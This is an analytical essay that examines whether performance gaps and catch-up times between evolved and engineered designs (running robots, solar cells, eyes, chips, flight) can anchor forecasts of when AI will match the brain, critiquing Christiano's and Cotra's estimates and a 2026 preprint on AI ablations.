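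Robots now beat the fastest people over at least three distances, so the 2024 statement by Burden and colleagues that animals were faster at every size is partly out of date. But the ostrich, the fastest two-legged animal, reaches about 70 km/h, while Tiangong Ultra averaged 41 km/h over 100 metres, including a standing start. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that four-legged robots also still lag behind mammals, and that for most of these robots, top performance rises roughly with motor power. Parts therefore still matter, but the paper argues that stronger motors alone will not close the gap, because animals also get speed from springy tendons and from the way their body segments move together.

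The Beijing half-marathon times also support an obvious reply to Burden and colleagues, that integration may be hard to start but quick to finish once the parts are good enough. In one year, the winning robot's speed rose from 0.36 to 1.14 times the speed of the current men's record. A forecaster waiting for robots to reach half the record speed would have had less than a year's warning before they exceeded it in full.

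But the whole process took much longer than that year. By 2017 the MIT Cheetah had motors with a torque of 86 N·m/kg, well within the range of muscle, and robots took about nine more years to beat the men's record. The parts were also still improving. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the winning team, told Reuters that the work on speed could carry over to structural reliability and cooling, both of which depend partly on better hardware. We therefore can't tell from the race how much of the gain came from integration alone.

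It also tested mainly speed, on a marked course with people ready to lift the runners. This help makes it hard to judge robustness, which is one of the three qualities that Burden and colleagues considered and the one a robot would need most in a forest or a collapsed building. Ranger and the Cornell walker came close to human efficiency long before any robot came close to human speed, but they could not run. Different machines have now matched people on different metrics, but a single human body can walk all day, sprint and get up after a fall.

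## How evolution and engineers search differently

Comparing a wing with an aircraft assumes that evolution and engineers do roughly the same kind of work. Many critics deny this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes a version of the objection against forecasts based on the brain's computing power. The biologist François Jacob gave the classic account of the difference in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). He wrote that an engineer foresees the product, has materials and machines made for the job, and gets close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Natural selection does none of these things and is more like a tinkerer who makes something usable out of string, scrap wood and old cardboard.

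Evolution and engineers can be compared even though they search differently, but a forecaster needs to know whether the difference systematically increases or decreases the measured performance gap or the time engineers took to close it.

### Selection for offspring

Natural selection favours a high score on a metric only as far as it helps an organism leave more descendants. Dairy breeders, for example, rely on the same inheritance and variation as natural selection but choose the parents by milk yield, and a modern dairy cow gives several times as much milk as a calf needs. If the best natural design on some metric scores only a fifth of what selection for that metric could have produced, engineers who match that design have reached only a fifth of what evolution could do. The gap on the logarithmic scale is then too high by log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7.

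This bias favours engineers most on abilities that hardly affected survival, such as mental arithmetic. It is probably small for the godwit's fuel economy, because a godwit that runs out of fat over the Pacific dies.

Jacob followed Darwin in thinking that imperfection is normal in living things, and quoted his example of the bee killed by its own sting. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, rejects the idea that organisms are "just good enough". An organism has to do many things and cannot be the best at all of them, so Vincent judges organisms against a Pareto curve, which gives the best possible score on one metric for each score on another. For example, a plant can connect every leaf directly to the stem, which takes a lot of tissue, or have leaves share routes, which makes some routes longer. Vincent cites experiments in which tomato plants achieved the best balance that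 theory allows. In poor conditions, such as low light, the balance shifted but stayed on the curve.

One trade-off in one species is weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, it shows why comparisons on a single metric favor machines such as the Cornell walker, which can give up all other abilities to do well on that metric.

### Ancestors that had to survive

Evolution reaches a design only through ancestors that all lived long enough to breed. Engineers can let prototypes fail, but an animal that broke down as often as the Cornell walker would leave no offspring.

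Jacob gives the lung and the eye as examples. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches formed there and gradually enlarged into lungs. Octopus and human eyes work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in the octopus and away from it in people. Human nerve fibres therefore run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. Turning the retina round would probably require intermediate eyes that saw worse, which selection would remove.

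Natural designs can perform worse than their materials allow, which makes them easier for engineers to match. The shortfall may be modest, though, since the human eye resolves about 70 per cent of the detail that physics permits even though its retina is the wrong way round.

The same restriction makes evolution's timescale a poor measure of difficulty. Most of the 364,000 generations in Nilsson and Pelger's model of the eye are needed for tiny changes to spread through a population, a process that an engineer who understands lenses can skip.

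Engineers face a weaker version of the restriction. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* (2025) treats the market as technology's counterpart to natural selection, except that engineers make the changes on purpose. A firm may go bankrupt before its poor early products lead to good ones. But governments and enthusiasts often pay for things that ordinary customers would not buy. For example, satellites used silicon solar cells long before the cells were cheap enough for houses.

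### Bodies that build themselves

Animals, like leaves, have to build and repair themselves at temperatures their cells can survive. Manufacturers can bake carbon fibre at more than 1,000 °C, which is partly why it is six times as strong as bone for its density, although, unlike bone, it does not heal when broken. Engineers therefore have an advantage in comparisons of strength, power or resistance to heat.

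At very small scales, evolution can have the advantage, because cells assemble their parts molecule by molecule, which factories mostly cannot do. In his comment on AI Impacts' plan, gavintaylor suggested that microscopic biological structures probably still outperform engineered ones in many areas. A list of design problems limited to wings, legs and hearts would miss most of that advantage.

### Foresight, borrowed parts and the choice of problems

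An engineer can reject a bad wing on paper, but natural selection can eliminate it only after a live animal has grown it. An engineer can also abandon a whole line of designs. Jacob pointed out in a later book, which the mailing-list post *Evolution as tinkerer, not engineer* quotes, that the electric bulb does not derive from the candle, nor the jet engine from the internal combustion engine.

Engineers can also reuse parts from one machine in another. Lithium-ion batteries became common in camcorders and phones, and were later used in the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone. Evolution lacks this freedom, since a bird cannot inherit sonar from a bat. Reuse speeds engineers up more as the stock of parts grows, so the time they needed to achieve powered flight in 1903 may overstate the time they would need now.

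These contrasts are less sharp than they look. Wagner and Rosen (2014), in *Spaces of the possible*, review nine features that biological and technological innovation share. Both involve trial and error, produce similar inventions independently, and change in bursts separated by long quiet periods. In both, information also passes between separate lineages, as when bacteria pick up genes from unrelated species. Engineers also tinker more than Jacob allowed. The jet engine may not descend from the piston engine, but its compressor and turbine were related to older superchargers and steam turbines.

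Wagner and Rosen explain the similarities between evolution and engineering by treating both as searches through a space of possible designs. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017) qualifies this view by noting that innovations also create new spaces to search. For example, nobody could have looked for a good web browser before computer networks existed. A list of shared features gives no estimate of how much the resulting designs will differ in performance.

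Engineers also tend to take up problems when success looks possible and drop them when it doesn't. The well-documented cases are therefore mostly ones that somebody judged manageable, which makes engineers look fast. People started trying to build thinking machines in the 1950s because the potential benefits were so large, even though they had hardly any of the necessary components. The usual lags between starting work and succeeding may therefore underestimate how long AI will take.

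Comparing evolution with engineers only on problems that evolution has solved is also biased against engineers, because it leaves out much of what they do best. Chemistry World notes, for example, that nature never had to stop a space shuttle from burning up.

### Copying

Engineers have copied some of evolution's designs, so the two sides of the comparison are not independent. Gebeshuber and Drack (2008) list Velcro, the upturned tips of aircraft wings and self-cleaning paints among products based on nature, and *Innovation Inspired by Nature* (2024) adds a bullet train with a nose shaped like a kingfisher's beak.

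Vincent describes an engineer who solved a problem by copying a wasp. Some wasps drill into wood with an egg-laying tube so thin that it should buckle when they push. The tube consists of three parts that slide along one another, with backward-pointing teeth at the tip. Two parts grip the sides of the hole while the third moves forward, so the wasp hardly has to push from outside. Ferdinando Rodriguez y Baena of Imperial College London wanted a probe that could steer through the brain around blood vessels, but could not see how to build one until he learned of the wasp.

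The probe's designer still had to make it soft enough to bend through brain tissue, unlike the wasp's stiff tube, and to replace the wasp's sense organs with X-ray maps. Fratzl (2007) argues in *Biomimetic materials research* that engineers working with materials also have to analyse how a natural structure works before they can use it.

Copying tends to shorten the time engineers need to match nature. It also makes resemblance weaker evidence that a problem has only one good solution. An aircraft wing may look like a bird's because no other design works well, or because the designer copied birds. For AI, the question is how much of the brain engineers can copy. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on nerve cells, but nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain.

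Engineered designs also depend on each other. Solar cells and light sensors both improved abruptly when engineers switched to silicon, and the 1954 solar cell and the CCD both came from Bell Laboratories. A forecaster who counts them as separate examples of sudden progress is largely counting the arrival of semiconductors twice. Silicon chips also control the robots that now outrun people.

Engineers benefit from knowing that a solution exists, even if they don't copy it. Suppose inventors think a device has an even chance of being possible and, if it is possible, that each decade of work has an even chance of producing it. After one failed decade they should put the odds of its being possible at one in three, and after two at one in five, and many would give up. Inventors who had seen birds fly would know that flight was possible, so they could blame their own designs and keep going. The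 numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why problems with a natural example may get solved sooner than others. Such problems can still be used to forecast AI, because the brain is a natural example too, but it would be a mistake to pool them with problems that have no known natural example, like time travel or room-temperature superconductors.

A natural example can also send people the wrong way. Inventors spent a long time on machines with flapping wings.

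### Twelve per cent similarity

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, tried to quantify how differently biology and technology solve problems. They started from TRIZ, a Russian system for inventors that the engineer Genrich Altshuller developed by studying patents. TRIZ treats a problem as a conflict in which improving one feature makes another worse, as when a thicker beam is stronger but heavier. It lists 39 such features along both sides of a table. The cell where two features meet suggests ways to resolve the conflict between them, drawn from 40 "inventive principles" such as dividing an object into segments or making it asymmetrical.

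The team then coded solutions from biology in the same terms. *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* (2026) reports that these covered 500 phenomena and 270 functions. The team also sorted the 40 principles into six fields according to what the solution changes. Their conference paper *A theoretical basis for biomimetics* lists the fields as energy, material, structure, space, time and information.

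Vincent and colleagues found only 12 per cent similarity between the principles that biology and technology use to solve problems. Technology mostly changes how much energy it uses, while biology mostly relies on information and structure. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* (2021) reports that changing energy use was the solution in about 60 per cent of cases in technology and 5 per cent in biology. The wasp fits this pattern because it relies on the structure of its drill, whereas the obvious engineering solution is to push harder on a thicker one.

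There are reasons to doubt the 12 per cent figure. Vincent himself wrote in 2023 that he knew of no record of which patents went into the TRIZ table, and of no statistical test of whether its categories overlap or leave gaps. Coding an animal in TRIZ terms also takes a lot of judgement. He assigns five principles to the wasp's tube, and another biologist might pick others.

The 12 per cent figure should also be compared with what chance would produce. If each cell held four principles drawn at random for technology and four for biology, the two sets would overlap by 10 per cent on average. If coders assigned each solution at random to one of the six fields, biology and technology would agree 17 per cent of the time. Both calculations simplify the actual comparison, but they suggest that the figure would be about 12 per cent if the methods were unrelated or the coding were mostly noise.

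The contrast over energy is more believable because it is large and fits gavintaylor's expectation that biology does best on efficiency. But the 12 per cent figure measures methods, not performance. A silicon solar cell works very differently from a leaf and is much more efficient, while an airliner burns kerosene in a turbine yet is about as efficient as a godwit.

### AI designs and mutations

A recent preprint, Spiro's *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), claims that the design of AI systems follows the same statistical laws as biological evolution, even though engineers do the designing. If he is right, foresight matters much less than the objection supposes.

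His data come from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one component of an AI system and measure how its performance changes. He compares them to mutations. Biologists describe mutations by their distribution of fitness effects, which records how often they harm an organism, help it or make no difference, and by how much. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 publications and based his main analysis on the 568 that removed a whole component. He expressed each result as a relative change:

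Δ = (score after the change − original score) / |original score|

The table compares the results with four of his eight organisms. The shape distance is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions after rescaling both to the same average and spread, so 0 means identical shapes.

| | Harmful (%) | Neutral (%) | Beneficial (%) | Shape distance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI components removed | 68 | 19 | 13 | – |
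| Bacteriophage φ6 (a virus) | 72 | 24 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Yeast | 60 | 37 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Fruit fly | 52 | 45 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Human | 55 | 40 | 5 | 0.20 |

The shape for AI is closest to that for the fruit fly, while the proportions of harmful, neutral and beneficial changes are closest to those for viruses. Spiro concludes that the shape depends on which designs are possible, not on who is searching. He attributes the larger share of beneficial changes to engineers' foresight, since they test changes they expect to work.

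That larger share depends heavily on how he gathered the data. He collected 140 ablations by hand and had a language model extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected changes was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of the extracted ones. He says this is because the hand-collected set contains only removals, while the extracted set includes substitutions that improve performance. But the 13 per cent in the table is for removals alone. If those 568 removals include all 140 hand-collected cases, about 17 per cent of the extracted removals were beneficial, compared with none of the hand-collected ones.

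Sign errors may explain some of the difference. The formula for Δ counts an increase as an improvement, which is wrong for metrics such as error rate, and the methods section contains no mention of a correction.

The match in shape is also weak. For most of the organisms, Spiro had access only to published summaries, such as the percentage of harmful mutations, so he generated artificial samples from them and compared the AI data with those. The fruit fly's 0.07 therefore partly reflects his assumptions about fruit flies. One parameter of the fitted curve for harmful changes is 0.65 for AI, which is above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 that he says it falls within. The three organisms in his comparison with published estimates have values of 0.4 or less.

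Any complicated machine might also produce this shape, because removing a part from something that works usually does some harm and occasionally does a lot. Spiro acknowledges this and cites software research in which deliberate code changes had similarly skewed effects. He replies that AI matches evolution in two other ways. The cumulative number of named AI designs follows an S-shaped curve, and different groups independently invented each of 14 features three to five times. But many running totals that speed up and then slow down fit an S-curve well, and he grants that AI researchers read each other's papers, while separate animal lineages cannot share innovations this way.

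Ablations are a poor stand-in for mutations. Researchers perform them on finished systems, often to show that a component they have just invented is useful, so harmful removals are probably overrepresented. Even if ablations and mutations had identical distributions of effects, that would be little evidence about performance gaps. A virus and a fruit fly have fairly similar distributions of mutation effects but very different abilities.

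### Regular gaps from unlike processes

Forecasters can accept nearly all of these differences and still defend the comparison. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy will still show which of two people weighs more. In the same way, write the measured gap for a problem as

g = f + b

where f is what the gap would be in a fair contest and b is the total effect of the biases. If b were the same for every problem, a forecaster would not need to know its value, because the brain's gap would include it too. The trouble comes from variation in b. Selection for offspring might add 0.7 to the gap on one problem and almost nothing on another, which is the difference between engineers being five times ahead and being level.

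Evolution and engineers work under the same physics, which is some reason to expect a regular gap between their results. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) argues that separate lineages should arrive at similar solutions because the laws of mathematics, physics and chemistry constrain all of them, even though a protein 1,000 units long has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than evolution could ever try. Flight supports the idea of a regular gap, since the same formula limits birds and aircraft and the best of each perform similarly. Comparing leaves with silicon solar cells doesn't support it, because photosynthesis and silicon have different limits. Shared physics produces a regular gap only where both sides are close to the same limit, and nobody has identified such a limit for intelligence.

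To make the reply convincing, someone would have to predict gaps or lags that they had not already seen. They would need to choose the metric for each problem in advance, perhaps using a general theory of "optimisation power" like those some forecasters have proposed. They would also need to treat designs that share a key part, such as silicon, as related cases. Their predictions would have to beat a simple guess based on the average of past cases. AI Impacts' list still has many problems that would suit this test, including adhesion, hearing and pumping blood, because nobody has yet compiled the figures for them.

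## Is there a common pattern across the cases?

The boldest proposed pattern is that, at any date, engineers trail evolution by roughly the same factor in every field. If so, a forecaster could measure the factor for hearts and cameras and apply it to the brain. The proposal rests mainly on an informal comparison by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy drew on it in 2020 when she used the brain's computing power to forecast transformative AI.

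### Christiano's comparison

In his eight pages from about 2018, Christiano mostly asked how much energy or mass a design needs to reach a given level of performance. Some entries instead cover the energy needed to make a device, or its payback period, the time it must run to return that energy. The table puts his results on the logarithmic scale, where −3 means engineers do a thousand times worse than nature.

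| Engineered design | Metric | Gap (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | −3 |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | −1 to −2 |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 |
| Solar panel | Payback period | −4 |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | −2 |
| V100 computer chip | Computation per watt | −1 to −2 |
| V100 computer chip | Energy to manufacture | −4 |
| Light sensor | Overall performance for its power | −3 to −4 |
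| Locomotion | Energy use | −2 |

He concluded that engineered designs are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent, but wanted a more representative set of cases.

The entries vary more than his summary suggests. Scott Alexander, who reproduced the table in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in 2022, notes that they span five orders of magnitude. Without the rows on manufacturing and payback, the six remaining entries average about −1.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so anyone who treated the brain as a seventh case would be uncertain by a factor of about 40 in each direction.

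The individual estimates are also rough. For computing, Christiano took the V100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, to perform 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the brain to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts. The brain's advantage per watt is then:

(10¹⁵ / 20) / (5 × 10¹³ / 300) = 300

That is 2.5 orders of magnitude. He subtracted about one order of magnitude, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain probably needs to, and partly because 10¹⁵ was at the top of his range for the brain.

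For the kidney, he guessed that an organ's energy use is proportional to its mass, which gives about half a watt. A dialysis machine that runs ten hours a week averages about 170 watts, or 340 times as much. But kidneys use an unusually large amount of energy for their size, about 8 per cent of a resting body's total. On his figure of 80 watts for the whole body, that is 6.4 watts, which lowers the factor to about 27. But dialysis does only part of a kidney's job, so a fair factor may be closer to his.

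His estimate of 50 watts for an artificial heart was an upper limit, and he expected the actual figure to be much lower. The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, uses 2 watts. Implanted pumps that assist this chamber now typically draw about 5 watts, so the gap may be only −0.4. For locomotion, he did not calculate energy use and gave only some notes on small drones and a robot arm.

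The manufacturing figures are the least reliable. Christiano converted prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which counts wages and profits as energy. He acknowledged that this could favor evolution by about a factor of ten. In the text behind the table, he put the gap in manufacturing cost between solar panels and leaves at six orders of magnitude, and was puzzled that his numbers implied a leaf could capture the energy needed to make it in about a minute.

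A slip explains most of the puzzle. He gave the mass of a rice leaf as 20 to 50 grams per square metre, but then used 40 grams as the mass of ten square metres. He also used the energy content of fresh spinach, which is mostly water, although leaf masses in that range normally refer to dried leaves. Ten square metres of leaf would weigh 200 to 500 grams dry and contain about 0.9 to 2.3 kWh. A fast-growing plant that stores 4.3 per cent of full sunlight would store that much energy in two to five hours, which fits the half-day doubling time he quoted for the fastest water plants.

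Making the same area of solar panel takes as much energy as the panel produces in one or two years, or roughly 3,700 to 7,300 kWh at five hours of full sun a day. The gap in manufacturing energy is therefore between three and four orders of magnitude instead of six. Nature's advantage is still enormous, but correcting one entry reduces it by more than two orders of magnitude, about as much as the difference between fields that the comparison is supposed to measure.

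### Cotra's factor of ten

Cotra used an estimate of the brain's computation to estimate how much an AI system would need. The brain's figure doesn't change over time, but AI methods improve. Using the figure unadjusted would have implied that researchers in 1980 needed no more computation than researchers in 2020, so she had to judge how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain's.

Cotra used Christiano's comparison as one input. She also matched AI systems with animals of similar computing power and asked which seemed more impressive. She thought AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was about as sophisticated as a honeybee. Alexander reasonably asks what the animals and AI systems are supposed to be impressive at. Cotra also lowered her estimate by about an order of magnitude because an AI system could be transformative without every skill that human ancestors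 needed to survive.

She chose a factor of ten by intuition, so an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain became 10¹⁶ for an AI system. She also widened the standard deviation by two orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude either side of that factor ranges from AI systems that need a tenth of the brain's computation to ones that need a thousand times as much. Christiano's gap therefore shifts the middle of her estimate a little but hardly narrows it.

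The two gaps also measure different things. Christiano's computing entry compares the energy a chip and a brain use per operation, whereas Cotra's factor is about how much a system achieves with each operation. Evidence about the first applies to the second only if the gap between evolved and engineered systems is similar across very different metrics.

### The theory behind a constant gap

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, invited people to dispute his view that Open Philanthropy had expected AI far too late. In one long reply, a commenter who is almost certainly Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that basing forecasts on the brain is a bad method but better than all the others. The commenter mentions having been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Shah took his PhD, and a 2019 interview that matches AI Impacts'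 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.

Shah calls the argument "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". He worries about the assumption that the gap at a given date is about the same in different fields, for which he knows of little support beyond Christiano's eight pages. But he also describes a theory that would make the assumption less strange. Evolution and engineers both search a huge space of possible designs. If both are still far from the best design, how well each does might depend largely on its optimisation power, which is roughly the share of the space that its search effectively covers. The gap would then depend on how evolution's optimisation power compares with that of engineers at the time, and hardly at all on the field.

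One simple way to write this, which is not in Shah's comment, is to suppose that performance in a field equals A × Sᵏ. Here S is optimisation power, A is a constant for the field, and k measures how strongly performance responds to more optimisation. If evolution has power S_N and engineers have S_E, the gap is:

g = k × log₁₀(S_E / S_N)

The constant A has dropped out, so fields can differ greatly in difficulty without affecting the gap, because difficulty holds back evolution and engineers equally. But g is the same in every field only if k is the same and engineers have put comparable effort into each. If only k varies, the gaps differ in size but have the same sign, so engineers are ahead in every field or behind in every field.

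Shah lists what would persuade him: exact rules for choosing metrics, more careful estimates, more cases, the same analysis for earlier dates such as 1950 or 2000, and a worked-out theory. He would also want to know why the AI case should compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, rather than the computation used to train each.

Another commenter in the thread questioned how much a weak argument should change anyone's mind, even if it is the best available. Someone can produce a weak argument for AI arriving in almost any year, so finding one for a particular year is little evidence that AI will arrive then. Shah answered that he gives the framework a medium probability of being a good way to think about the subject, and that even a rough argument can change people's views a lot if they start with almost no information. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the tests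 he proposed more important, and existing data are enough to try two of them.

### More cases

The table below lists the gaps for flight, sunlight, light detection and running, mostly measured by energy or mass, as Christiano preferred. For running, it compares the MIT Cheetah robot with a running person, who uses about twice as much energy per metre as someone walking.

| Field | Metric | Gap (log₁₀) |
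|---|---|---|
| Flight | Mass × distance per unit of energy | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Sunlight | Share of energy converted in full sun | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Sunlight | Share of energy stored as fuel over a year | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Light detection | Share of photons registered | about 0.95 |
| Light detection | Power used | about −1.5 |
| Walking | Cost of transport | about 0 |
| Running | Cost of transport | about −0.1 |
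| Running | Speed over a half-marathon | about 0.1 |
| Running | Usable energy per kilogram of battery or fat | about −1.0 |
| Running | Strength of the frame for its density | about 0.8 |

None of the ten falls in Christiano's range of −2 to −3, and the median is close to zero. The gaps also have different signs. A solar cell is about seven times as efficient as a fast-growing plant at converting sunlight, while a phone's camera sensor uses perhaps thirty times as much power as a retina. Both differences are too large to be explained by imprecise figures. So the version of the theory in which k varies but engineers have the same relative optimisation power everywhere fails too.

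Engineers have surely put more effort into some fields than others, and a defender could use this to explain the differences in performance. But a forecaster would then need to know the optimisation power behind each field, and nobody has a way to measure it separately from the performance it is supposed to explain.

Christiano's gaps are larger partly because he combined metrics. For light sensors, he used a study comparing digital cameras with the eye and picked the most balanced camera, which was from 2003. It used ten times as much power as the eye, responded ten times more slowly and was a hundred times less precise. He multiplied these shortfalls to get a gap of −4, then reduced the gap because the study measured the eye at its best on each metric. For example, the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its field of view. Multiplying can make sense where a designer can trade one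 quality for another, but it makes the gap grow with each metric on which engineers are behind.

Still, all ten gaps are within a factor of about thirty in either direction, which is some evidence against the extreme view that natural and engineered designs are too different to compare. Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky's objections, gives the telescope as an example of a device that works like an eye but differs by so many orders of magnitude that comparison is hopeless. A telescope does collect far more light, but relative to the width of its opening, a good one resolves only about 1.4 times as much detail as an eye, so even here the gap depends on the metric.

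### Earlier dates

The second test is whether the pattern also held in the past. Nature's score is effectively fixed, so a field's gap changes only when its engineers' designs improve. For the gap to be the same across fields at every date, designs in every field would have to improve by the same factor over any given period.

If one field improves by a fraction r₁ a year and another by r₂, their gaps move apart each year by:

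log₁₀((1 + r₁) / (1 + r₂))

| Metric | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flight efficiency | 1903 to late 1980s | 3% |
| Silicon cell efficiency | 1954 to 1960 | 15% |
| Silicon cell efficiency | 1960 to 2026 | 1% |
| Computation per watt | 2000 to about 2018 | about 58% |
| Winning robot's speed in the Beijing half-marathon | 2025 to 2026 | 219% |

The computing figure of 58 per cent a year comes from Christiano's estimate that chips improve by an order of magnitude every five years. If flight improves by 3 per cent a year, two gaps that start out equal will differ by a factor of ten after little more than five years. Christiano's history section is therefore evidence against a lasting pattern. By his estimates, computers were about three orders of magnitude further behind the brain in 2000 than in 2018, while solar cells became only slightly more efficient over the same period.

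Larger collections of data also show very different rates. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost records for 66 technologies. Costs tended to fall exponentially, but each technology had its own rate, which for solar modules was about 10 per cent a year. They modelled each cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that it drifts downwards on average but takes random steps around the drift. They then tested the model by using data up to earlier dates to forecast later costs that were already known. The forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast in a similar way across technologies, but the rate of progress has to be estimated from each technology's own history.

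Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) covered far more technologies in *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies*. They sorted almost all US patents into 1,757 fields and estimated how fast each field improves from how central its patents are in the citation network. Their estimates range from about 2 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to more than 200 per cent for some kinds of software. About 80 per cent of the fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year. These rates are predicted from patents, not measured directly from performance, so individual figures could be far from the true rates. But even between a field improving by 5 per cent a year and one improving by 25 per cent, the ratio of performance would grow about tenfold in 13 years.

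Neither study was about matching nature, and many of the technologies have no natural counterpart. The gap might still be constant for some metrics that both evolution and engineers have strongly optimised, but supporters of this idea would have to name those metrics before looking at the rates of progress. On current evidence, similar gaps in 2018 would be partly a coincidence of timing, because the fields were progressing at different speeds and their gaps would soon differ.

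For a forecast about AI, the difference in rates may matter more than the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, a measure that combines spending, chip prices and better algorithms. She could not have learned this from the gap, which she took from slower fields.

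### Physical limits and missing cases

In at least some fields, small gaps can be explained more simply by both sides being near the same physical limit than by similar optimisation power. If a natural design reaches a share s of the best score that physics allows, engineers can lead by at most a factor of 1/s, or −log₁₀(s) on the logarithmic scale. A person with excellent sight resolves about 70 per cent of the detail that the pupil permits, so the largest possible gap is 0.15. The eye registers about 10 per cent of photons in dim light, which caps the gap at 1.0. A plant in rapid growth stores 4.3 per cent of sunlight, and physicists put the limit for an ideal stack of many solar cell layers under concentrated light at about 87 per cent, so that gap cannot exceed 1.3.

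Limits like these explain why several gaps in the table are modest and some have barely changed for decades. They also make those fields poor evidence for Shah's theory, which applies only where both evolution and engineering are far from the optimum. Of the entries so far, the power use of image sensors and computer chips best fits this condition. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly seven orders of magnitude more than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature. An operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this, but it is probably still large.

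The gaps for image sensors and computer chips are both about −1.5, but this match is very weak support for the theory. Both devices are silicon chips made in the same kind of factory. The computing figure is also from about 2018, and chips have become more efficient since then.

The choice of cases could also create an apparent pattern. Christiano noticed that for many organs, a design a hundred times less efficient than nature's would be useless as a medical implant, so nobody has tried to build one. He left out most of the liver's functions because they were too poorly understood to copy, and he worried that the same might be true of exactly the hardest things biology does.

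Suppose the true gaps were spread evenly between −8 and 0, and engineers only attempted problems where they could get within a factor of a thousand of nature. Their devices would then have gaps between −3 and 0, averaging −1.5. Someone who compared those devices with nature would find a small and fairly consistent gap, although the true gaps were larger and more varied overall. These numbers are invented, but Christiano's remark about implants suggests that similar selection affects his sample.

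The choice of comparisons can also hide the largest engineering leads. Machines outperform organisms by factors of more than ten thousand in refuelling rate and smallest detectable strain, for example, but few people would choose these metrics because the contest seems so one-sided. If someone compiling a list leaves out both the problems that are hopeless for engineers and those that are trivial, evolution and engineers will look closely matched on the rest.

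### Passing the natural level

Even without a constant gap, the amount of warning would be predictable if engineers usually took about the same time to pass nature's level. AI Impacts has studied how long AI took to cross the range of human performance at several tasks. These times are the closest available substitute for data on narrow mental abilities, so they bear directly on whether intelligence behaves like other design problems. The table compares them with three of the physical cases.

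| Problem | Stretch covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cell efficiency | Half of nature's level to matching it | Almost none |
| Half-marathon speed | Half of the men's record speed to beating it | Under 1 year |
| ImageNet picture recognition | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
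| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Flight efficiency | Half of nature's level to matching it | Roughly 45 to 70 years |

The mental tasks took between 3 and 50 years, which is within the range for the physical ones. This gives some support to putting them in the same reference class, though the physical range is so wide that almost any result would have fitted. In board games, programs spent decades inside the human range, which counts against the argument by Yudkowsky and others that AI will pass people abruptly because the difference between the least and most able humans is tiny on any wider scale.

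However, the human ranges differ in width, and the time to cross one is its width divided by the speed of progress. The range in chess is very wide, because a champion beats a beginner essentially every time. The range used for picture recognition was much narrower, running from a person without training on the task to a person with it. The difference between three years and fifty could therefore reflect different widths as much as different speeds. Natural selection also never favoured skill at board games, so the world champion doesn't show how well evolution could do at chess. Evolution did select for recognising objects, and that range was crossed the fastest of the five, but a single case with a narrow range is weak evidence.

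A separate AI Impacts project, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), investigated the related question of whether progress tends to be smooth or sudden. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. If bridges had been getting longer by 5 metres a year and a new one beat the record by 500 metres, the jump would equal 100 years of progress. Across 37 technological trends, the project found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years of progress on at least one metric, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a ceramic superconductor in 1987. The project had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ten out of 37 overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally.

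The Vickers Vimy produced one of the ten. In 1919 a modified Vimy made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a huge jump in how fast passengers could cross the ocean. Its energy efficiency was unremarkable, so a forecaster who tracked only efficiency would have seen nothing unusual that year.

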